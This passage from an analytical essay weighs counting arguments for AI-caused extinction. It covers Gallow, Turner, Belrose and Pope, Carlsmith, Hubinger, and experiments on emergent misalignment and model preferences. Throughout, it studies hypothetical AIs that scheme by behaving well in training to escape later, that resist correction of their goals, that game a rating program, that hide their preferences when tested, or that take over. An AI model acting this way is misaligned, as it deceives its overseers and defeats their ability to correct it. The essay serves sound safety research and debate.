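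Probabilities might still favour some behaviour over other behaviour. Gallow proves that with random desires, any two acts are equally likely to be the better one. If a machine can only kill everyone or spare everyone, the chance of each is 50%, however many lethal arrangements of atoms there are. This is consistent with the ten-outcome example, where the survivable outcome had to rank above nine others at once. It ranks above each of them half the time and above all of them one time in ten. The example with the digits of pi clearly shows the difference between comparing two options and picking the best of several, since the two kinds of machine disagree about every pair of options but agree that leaving people alone is not the best of the three. It meets Gallow's first two assumptions and breaks only the third.

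When there are more than two acts, Gallow finds that some are more likely than others to be best. One bias is toward acts that leave less to chance. A gamble's expected utility is an average over many worlds, so good and bad values partly cancel. If an act is certain to lead to one world, its expected utility varies as much as the value of a single world. If it is equally likely to lead to any of ten worlds, its expected utility varies only 1/√10, or about a third, as much. The certain act is therefore more likely to be the best of several, and also more likely to be the worst. In Gallow's example with three acts, their chances of being best are about 38%, 33% and 29%.

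Gallow argues that this bias might not favour killing people, even if a world without them would be more predictable, because the success of a plan to kill them could depend on how they respond. If an attack had a 50% chance of succeeding, that uncertainty would count against choosing it.

Another bias supports Turner's argument. Suppose an agent with random desires is offered ten prizes, one per day, and the game ends when it takes one. It takes the first prize only if that prize is its favorite, so it waits 90% of the time. More generally, Gallow finds that an agent with random desires tends to prefer choices that lead to more choices.

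But preferring more choices is different from trying to stay alive. In one of Gallow's examples, an agent can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of death. If it survives, it faces the same decision again. Playing allows many more plans, so an agent with random desires will probably play. Gallow adds that a future without people could contain fewer choices, because other agents keep creating situations that require a decision.

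He also finds that agents often prefer to keep their present desires. In his simplest case, an agent that keeps its desires can choose the better of two worlds, while one that changes them gets a third world. If the values of the three worlds are independent draws from the same distribution, the agent keeps its desires two times in three. Such an agent might resist people who wanted to correct its target, though we can't infer from this whether it would kill them.

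A reader argued online that nearly all random desires would make control over the future very valuable, so most agents would gather intelligence, technology and resources early and use them later. Gallow answered that he was "not at all confident about what would happen" in that decision. An agent's choice can also depend on whether it commits to a complete plan at the start or decides again at each stage. He concludes in the paper that the biases he found "at best weakly support" the view that superintelligence would probably lead to catastrophe.

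Gallow's results are a good reply to anyone who infers catastrophe from random desires alone. They are weaker evidence that real machines would be safe, because his third assumption treats desires about similar worlds as no more related than desires about dissimilar ones. The pi machine is dangerous because its score keeps rising with more resources, and random desires of this kind have no equivalent of that score.

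### An orbit is not a forecast

If nine tenths of an orbit favours a lethal outcome, the chance of one is nine tenths only if all members of the orbit are equally likely. Suppose the designers of Pac-Man give the ghost the lowest value 95% of the time. Two of the six rows in the table still favour the ghost, but Pac-Man runs into it at most 5% of the time.

Turner's theorems also apply when we are uncertain about the target. Whatever probabilities we assign to possible targets, at least half of the rearrangements of those probabilities favour the larger set of options, apart from ties. But the probabilities we actually assign may be among the exceptions, and they should be if we have good evidence that designers can avoid giving a machine certain targets.

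Thorstad illustrates the problem with a person who can help an old lady across the street or rob her. He values helping at 1 and robbing at −100. Swapping the two values gives the other member of the orbit, but it would be odd to say that he could easily have had those values. Suppose he could also blackmail or murder her. There are then 24 ways to assign four values to the four actions, and a crime has the highest value in 18 of them, but the longer list of crimes does not make him any more likely to commit one.

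Similarly, Thorstad argues that a machine need not be lucky to prefer shutting down to harming people. A superintelligence with imperfect training and some capacity for moral learning could reliably arrive at that preference. Turner's dissertation contains a reply to part of this argument. An intelligent AI may know what people want and still not do it, because knowing what people want doesn't make it want the same thing. The man in Thorstad's example also has a conscience, which is why the number of possible crimes doesn't matter.

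Defenders of the theorems can fairly say that if no set of values is safe in every arrangement, something has to put the values in a safe one. But this can take little information. In the example with the switches, thirty bits were enough to save everyone. Whether a real machine ends up with the equivalent of those thirty bits depends on how its target forms, which for current AI systems happens mostly through training.

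## Whether training selects goals in a way that counting can predict

Most current AI systems are *neural networks*, programs whose behaviour depends on a long list of adjustable numbers called *parameters*. Training usually starts from random parameters and uses *gradient descent*, which repeatedly changes them a little in whatever direction reduces the network's errors on a set of examples. A vast number of parameter lists would do about equally well on those examples, but the networks they describe could behave very differently on other inputs. P3 therefore depends on which of these lists gradient descent tends to reach.

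### A parody about overfitting

In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024), Belrose and Pope argued that counting possible goals can't predict which ones training will select. Despite the title, they mostly attack the claim that AIs will become *schemers*, rather than the claim that AI will cause human extinction. Schemers behave well during training so that they can later escape, gain power and pursue goals of their own.

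Carlsmith described a counting argument for this claim in a report on scheming. An AI that isn't scheming needs fairly specific goals to do well in training. A schemer can have almost any long-term goal, because playing along with training improves its chances of pursuing that goal later. So more possible schemers than non-schemers do well in training, and other things being equal, training will probably produce a schemer.

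Belrose and Pope apply the same reasoning to networks that *overfit*, meaning they fit their training examples but fail on new ones. A network has to compute something fairly specific to *generalize*, or get new examples right too, but an overfitting network can do anything on new examples. So more possible networks overfit than generalize, and by this reasoning training will probably produce one that overfits.

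Their test case is an experiment in which a network learned to add numbers of up to four digits. There are 10,000 × 10,000 = 100 million such problems and 19,999 possible sums, so the number of ways to assign a sum to every problem is

19,999^100,000,000 ≈ 10^430,100,828

The network trained on 992 addition problems. About 10^430,096,561 of the assignments get all 992 right. The share of these that also get more than half of the remaining problems right was too small for Belrose and Pope's software to compute, but a rough calculation puts it at one in 10^185,000,000. A random draw from the assignments that fit the training problems would almost never produce a network that can add, yet networks trained on this task do generalize.

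The count also implies that larger networks should generalize worse, since they can represent more of the bad assignments. In practice, wider networks usually generalize better. Tom Goldstein and colleagues built networks that generalize badly by rewarding them for failing on examples outside the training set. These "poisoned" networks got nearly all the training examples right but less than 53% of new ones, where guessing would get 50%. Their parameters were usually close to those of a normally trained network, which got 98.5% of new examples right, so gradient descent found the good network even though there were bad ones nearby.

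Belrose and Pope conclude that even if there are more networks or goals of one kind than another, we can't infer that training is likely to produce that kind. After also rejecting other arguments for scheming, they put the chance that it emerges spontaneously in future AI systems at perhaps 0.1% or less.

### Whether goals come before behaviour

A defender of counting could answer that it is better to count goals than behaviours. The philosopher Michael Huemer would apply the principle of indifference only to variables that explain others. If an AI had a general mechanism for achieving goals and a separate slot for its current goal, the goal in the slot would explain the AI's behaviour. We might then spread our uncertainty evenly over the possible goals.

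Belrose and Pope don't expect training to produce an engine with a slot for any goal. Such an engine has to keep information that is useless for its current goal, and networks usually perform better when trained as a whole for a task than when assembled from separate parts. On this view, an AI learns many habits that depend on context, and "goal" is people's name for a pattern in the resulting behaviour.

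They add that even an explicit goal inside a system may not control what the system does. In their example, a hospital planner has a language model write many plans for operations and picks the one that another program rates least likely to lead to a lawsuit. Given enough plans, the planner would pick one that fools the rating program, such as cleaning the operating room repeatedly without ever performing surgery. It wouldn't seize power or start blackmailing the hospital's managers. This is only partly reassuring, because the planner has still found an extreme outcome that scores well and leaves the patients untreated.

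### What carries over to human survival

The parody weakens P3. Even if most targets that fit an AI's training have best outcomes that don't include people, it doesn't follow that training will probably produce one of those targets. To predict that, we would first have to know which targets gradient descent favours, just as predicting that training will produce addition requires knowing that gradient descent favours it over nearly all the other assignments that fit the 992 problems.

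The 0.1% figure doesn't carry over, because people could die without any scheming. If nobody could stop the pi machine, it could announce its plans, and its builders might have chosen its target on purpose. The parody doesn't affect the competition version either. A company might deliberately train an AI to keep increasing sales or research results, and more resources would keep helping the AI do that.

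The evidence on generalization also comes from a limited range. In the addition experiment, the test problems came from the same set of 100 million problems as the training problems. P3 is about the best outcomes for a target, which an AI could bring about only with far more power than it had in training. A rule that generalizes well within the familiar range can still fail disastrously far outside it, a problem known as extremal Goodhart.

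The discussion under *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* included a case of imperfect generalization. Researchers trained an agent on a video game in which a coin always lay at the right-hand edge of the level, and the agent learned to go right rather than to collect the coin. When the researchers placed the coin randomly in just a couple of percent of the training levels, the agent learned to collect it. Counting goals would have predicted neither result. The mistaken goal was very simple, and a few extra examples replaced it with the intended goal rather than one of the countless strange goals that also fit. But the researchers could correct the mistake only because they could see it and train again.

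### Counting parameter settings

Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, replied that the parody counts the wrong things. He agreed that counting functions, such as the assignments of sums to problems, is never sound, but wrote that his own arguments count the programs or parameter settings that implement each function. Suppose a learner sees a few points on a straight line. Countless programs continue the line, because we can add any amount of useless code to the shortest one. If we count functions instead, there is only one that continues the line, and there are countless others that memorize the points and do something arbitrary everywhere else.

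Suppose a simplified network has 1,000 bits of memory. Memorizing the training examples takes 500 bits, and the other 500 determine what the network does with new examples. A simple rule that fits all the training examples takes only 100 bits, and the other 900 then have no effect.

| What the network does | Bits left free | Parameter settings | Different functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorizes the examples | 500 | 2^500 | 2^500 |
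| Follows the simple rule | 900 | 2^900 | 1 |

If we count functions, memorization wins by 2^500 to 1. If we count settings, the rule wins by 2^400 to 1.

Experiments suggest that real networks are somewhat like this. In *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, Scherlis and Belrose (2025) moved a trained network's parameters in many directions and recorded how far they could go before its behaviour changed noticeably. They used these distances to estimate the chance that randomly drawn starting parameters would land in the same neighbourhood. For Pythia 31M, a small language model, they estimated a chance of about 1 in 10^360,000,000. They also found that networks that generalize badly have smaller neighbourhoods. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) reports a similar result for image recognition, using 6,000 images from one standard collection and 5,000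 from another. Networks that had also learned some deliberately mislabelled images typically filled much less parameter space, and the difference was noticeable even when those images added only about 3% to the training data.

These findings support the *volume hypothesis*, which holds that training tends to reach the kinds of low-error network that fill the most parameter space. Scherlis and Belrose think the strictest form is probably false, since gradient descent doesn't sample exactly in proportion to volume. A weaker form would still make some counting reasonable, provided that we count parameter settings.

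Filling a tiny share of the space of possible networks does not imply a tiny probability of being reached by training. Training reached Pythia's neighbourhood, which fills one part in 10^360,000,000 of that space. If safe networks fill an equally small share, that alone is no reason to expect training to miss them. The relevant comparison is between safe and dangerous networks that both do well in training.

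Nobody has made that comparison for human survival. Hubinger himself said we don't understand the parameter space well enough to count in it effectively. Scherlis and Belrose's method compares networks by their behaviour on a set of test inputs, and two networks could behave alike on all of them but act differently if they controlled the Earth's surface.

### Goals that never cause an error

A commenter under the same essay argued that counting and simplicity are two ways of looking at one fact, since a simpler specification leaves more bits free and so is contained in more settings of the bits. The instruction "the goal is helpfulness" is longer than "the goal is" followed by whatever random bits are in memory. More settings therefore contain the shorter instruction, and an AI built that way has a random goal.

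In the addition experiment, a random rule would have given wrong sums, so training would have corrected it. But a random goal might never cause an error, because an AI that understands its situation well enough to scheme will give the right answers during training whatever its goal is. This is an important difference from overfitting, where the training examples rule out most wrong rules.

However, the reply depends on something like the goal slot that Belrose and Pope doubt, and on the AI becoming capable of scheming before training has shaped its goals. The agent in the coin game learned to go right without understanding its training, so its mistake showed up as soon as the coin was somewhere else. The commenter agreed that such agents are nowhere near capable of scheming, and wasn't sure that scheming is a good way to think about the best language models either. The commenter also granted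 that a schemer has to do extra computation to keep track of both the truth and its cover story, which counts against scheming, though perhaps only slightly.

Hubinger also limits his worry to certain kinds of training. He thinks a system that has only learned to predict text is unlikely to behave deceptively, and is more concerned about what later training could add.

### A count as a starting estimate

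Carlsmith replied that Belrose and Pope had mainly attacked a stricter argument than the one he relies on. His "hazy" version starts from the impression that an AI could end up scheming in many ways. Without some reason to think that training avoids them, he gives scheming substantial weight. He doesn't infer that schemers are likely just because there are many possible schemers, since training might favour other systems.

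He compares this to guessing where a man called Bob ate on Saturday. Bob's city has a thousand Chinese restaurants, a hundred Mexican ones and one Indian one, so if we know nothing else, Chinese is a sensible guess. Suppose we then learn that Bob went golfing last week, although the city has ten times as many cinemas as golf courses. Counting would have misled us about his hobby, but that hardly affects our guess about his dinner. Our guess would change more if we learned that Bob had gone looking for a Mexican restaurant in another city full of Chinese ones.

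If we count every restaurant equally, our starting estimate of the chance that Bob ate Chinese food is 1,000/1,101, or 91%. Ordinary evidence about his tastes can reverse that estimate. If it makes each Mexican restaurant a hundred times as likely as each of the others, the chance that he ate Mexican food becomes 10,000/11,001, also 91%.

Carlsmith and his critics disagree about what to conclude from the success of neural networks. If that success resembles Bob's golf, we can conclude that counting sometimes goes wrong, but not much about scheming. To show that it resembles his search for a Mexican restaurant, someone would have to identify a property that training favours and schemers lack. Simplicity is the usual explanation for why networks generalize, but a schemer's goals might be simple too. Belrose and Pope object that the hazy version of the counting argument still spreads probability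 over an ill-defined set of "ways" to become a schemer.

Carlsmith is right that a count can be a reasonable place to start, but only if we are ready to revise it. Someone certain that training draws at random from all the assignments that fit the training data would have to regard every network that can add as an extraordinary coincidence. Someone who gives random drawing a 90% chance, and gives the other 10% to the hypothesis that training favours simple rules, would also expect overfitting at first, but a single network that learns to add would change their mind. An estimate about goals could change just as easily, but an equally decisive observation is hard to get because we would need to see what an AI does when nobody can stop it.

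Another commenter pointed out that overfitting used to be a serious problem and engineers had to find ways around it. When a network generalizes badly, they can collect more varied examples and retrain it. So the good record of neural networks comes partly from a natural tendency of gradient descent and partly from engineers' repeated attempts, which would be impossible after an AI killed everyone.

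### The comparison with creationism

Natural selection keeps small improvements and builds on them, so evolution can produce proteins that would almost never form by chance. Creationists leave this out when they calculate the odds of a working protein forming by chance, arrive at something like one in 10^77, and conclude that evolution could not have produced it. Gyges gives the example of the proteins behind human colour vision. The one for green would practically never form from scratch by chance, but it is about 96% the same as the one for red, so a few changes can turn one into the other.

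Gyges thinks that arguments from the size of the space of possible minds leave out training in the same way. Yudkowsky has written that if minds can be a million bits long, a claim about all minds has 2^1,000,000 chances to be false. But if we picked a network's parameters at random, we would almost certainly get one that outputs noise, and nobody would use it. Developers instead start from existing systems and train them on data that comes mostly from people. Gyges argues that current methods make it hard to build anything reasonably intelligent without giving it a lot of information about humans. Developers can also study each system before they build the next, much as a civil engineer can check whether a particular bridge will stand without considering every possible arrangement of steel and concrete.

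Gyges concedes that some training objectives, such as pure mathematics, have nothing to do with people, and that a system trained only on these would probably learn few human values. Gyges also concedes that values about people can be bad for people. For example, negative utilitarianism gives priority to reducing suffering, which is the goal that made Muehlhauser and Helm's machine lethal. Gyges concludes that careless developers could cause a catastrophe, and denies only that they are certain to.

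The comparison has a weakness, because selection explains how a process hits a small target only if something selects for that target. Proteins work because animals with broken ones left fewer descendants. Hedgehogs curl up when a fox approaches, which often saves them, but they also curl up in front of cars. They evolved before there were cars, so nothing favoured hedgehogs that ran away from them.

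Training can favour AIs that give helpful answers and avoid harming people in the situations they meet. It can't have favoured AIs that would leave people alive after taking over the Earth, because no AI has been in that position. If a future AI does spare people, it will have to be because of something training did favour, such as a general regard for them. That is quite possible, since such regard would produce good behaviour in many training situations, but the history of proteins doesn't show that it will happen.

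Gyges also relies on small steps. He concedes that things could go very wrong if researchers misjudged the size of a step. An AI that people can stop might need only a modest gain in ability to become one they can't, and the researchers might not notice until they tried to stop it.

### Legs among possible animals

The dispute resumed online in May 2026, in a discussion of counting arguments in AI safety. The opening post used Bertrand's puzzle about chords to argue that calling a goal "random" has no definite meaning until we know how the goal arises. It compared a list of possible goals to a Mercator map, which makes Greenland look almost as large as Africa, and said that describing AIs by their goals could distort their relative numbers just as badly.

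A critic answered with a counting argument about every possible setting of an enormous language model's parameters. Some settings would make the model a superintelligence, but the critic expected only a vanishingly small fraction of those to be friendly.

The post's author replied with an example from biology. Of all the DNA sequences that would produce an organism at least as intelligent as a mouse, only a tiny fraction would produce one with legs. Most would produce blobs of brain or other thinking tissue. Yet natural selection readily produces animals with legs. The author added that nobody really knows how hard it is to set up a process that just as readily produces AIs that don't kill us.

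The example shows that something can be extremely rare among possibilities but common among results. But legs help an animal find food and escape danger, so selection favours them directly. Whales, which descend from four-legged land animals, lost their hind legs after moving into the water. Sparing people has a comparable advantage for AI systems now, because developers and customers reject obviously hostile systems. An AI that no longer needed anyone's approval would lose that advantage. Whether its good behaviour would outlast the pressure that produced it depends on how that behaviour is built into the system and on what would weaken it.

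By the end, the two sides were closer than they first appeared. The critic offered figures, saying they were made up for illustration. The chance that a random superintelligent network is friendly was 1 in 10^9999. Starting from a network trained on existing data raised the chance to about 20%, and further training raised it to perhaps 50%. Nearly all of the change in these figures comes from beliefs about training. The post's author accepted that counts provide some evidence, but gave them less weight the further they were from how developers actually train AI.

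### Turner's change of mind

Turner, whose theorems about rearranged targets are among the most elaborate counting results in the field, had already turned against such arguments in 2024. He regretted the thousands of hours he had spent on the power-seeking theorems and described himself as something of an expert on irrelevant counting arguments. He thinks the counting argument for scheming gives essentially no evidence that a language model trained on text and then on human feedback will become dangerous by itself. Recovering the argument would require estimating how much of parameter space leads to scheming, which he considers much harder than counting functions.

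Turner's conclusion is about that kind of training. He excludes systems trained to be autonomous, and says he is not arguing that AI is easy to make safe. He still worries that people will turn AIs into agents and give them large projects, that competition will push companies to hand over decisions, and that governments will misuse AI. The competition version of the argument could apply to a system built in any of these ways, so Turner can reject the counting argument without concluding that people would survive such a system.

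### What trained models prefer

Critics have also asked for evidence about the preferences that training produces. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, a response to Yudkowsky and Soares, objects that they support their prediction of alien preferences with an analogy to evolution and offer no theory that data could refute. Several recent experiments on language models bear on this prediction.

Mazeika and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, had models choose the outcome they preferred from pairs drawn from a list of 500. For each model, they then looked for a single set of numerical values that would account for its choices. These values fitted the choices of larger models better, which means that larger models had more consistent preferences. Some of the values were disturbing. For example, the choices of OpenAI's GPT-4o implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese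 life.

These preferences are very different from a random draw. If a model's values were chosen independently at random, it would prefer more deaths to fewer half the time, and no stable exchange rate between lives would emerge. GPT-4o seems to place positive value on human lives, although its developers presumably never intended the exchange rate. The method is limited, however, because a model that must choose between two outcomes will produce a preference even if it would otherwise have called them equal. Its answers also may not match what it would do if it could bring the outcomes about.

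In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) took a finished model, GPT-4o, and trained it further on a narrow task. They used 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with code and receives code with a hidden security flaw. They then asked the model questions unrelated to programming. On a selected set of these, it gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time, including the claim that AIs should enslave humans. The original model gave no such answers to the same questions. The effect disappeared when the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a class on computer security.

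The 6,000 examples covered only code, so they did not determine what the model should say about anything else. If training had chosen those other answers at random, they would mostly have been gibberish. Instead the model often behaved like a villain, a character it could have learned from human writing, so its new behaviour was hostile to humans even though it came from human data.

Soligo and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard*, studied why the harm spreads. They could confine a model's bad advice to one field, such as medicine, only by penalizing changes in its behaviour elsewhere. Without the penalty, the models became harmful in general. The general solution fitted the training data more efficiently than the narrow one and was more stable when the researchers disturbed the model's parameters. This resembles the results on parameter volume,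 where the networks that generalized well also tolerated larger changes, except that here the pattern that generalized most easily was harmful.

Further training can also reverse the effect. Wang and colleagues (2025), at OpenAI, reported in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* that training on a few hundred harmless examples was enough to make such a model behave well again. As in the coin game, a small amount of the right data had a large effect.

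For P3, these experiments mean we should not treat the targets of AI systems as random, because human data makes some targets far more likely than others. Many of the likely ones involve people. That helps people survive if the result is even a slight concern for the living, at least where sparing them requires an AI to give up almost nothing, but not if the result is a character who wants people dead. A designer who knew only that a model's values came from human writing would not know which to expect.

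None of these models was a strong optimizer in P2's sense. The experiments measured answers to questions, and a model whose answer is that AIs should enslave humans has no means of doing it. The experiments also don't show what happens when an AI can pursue a value to an extreme. A preference for saving lives might lead a weak system to give good medical advice and a very powerful one to keep everyone alive but sedated in a safe room.

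Future training may also rely less on imitating human text and more on rewarding success in long tasks. Data about people would then have less influence on the result. If a system could recognize that it was being tested and had a reason to hide its preferences, we could learn very little about its target from its answers to questions like those of Mazeika and Betley.
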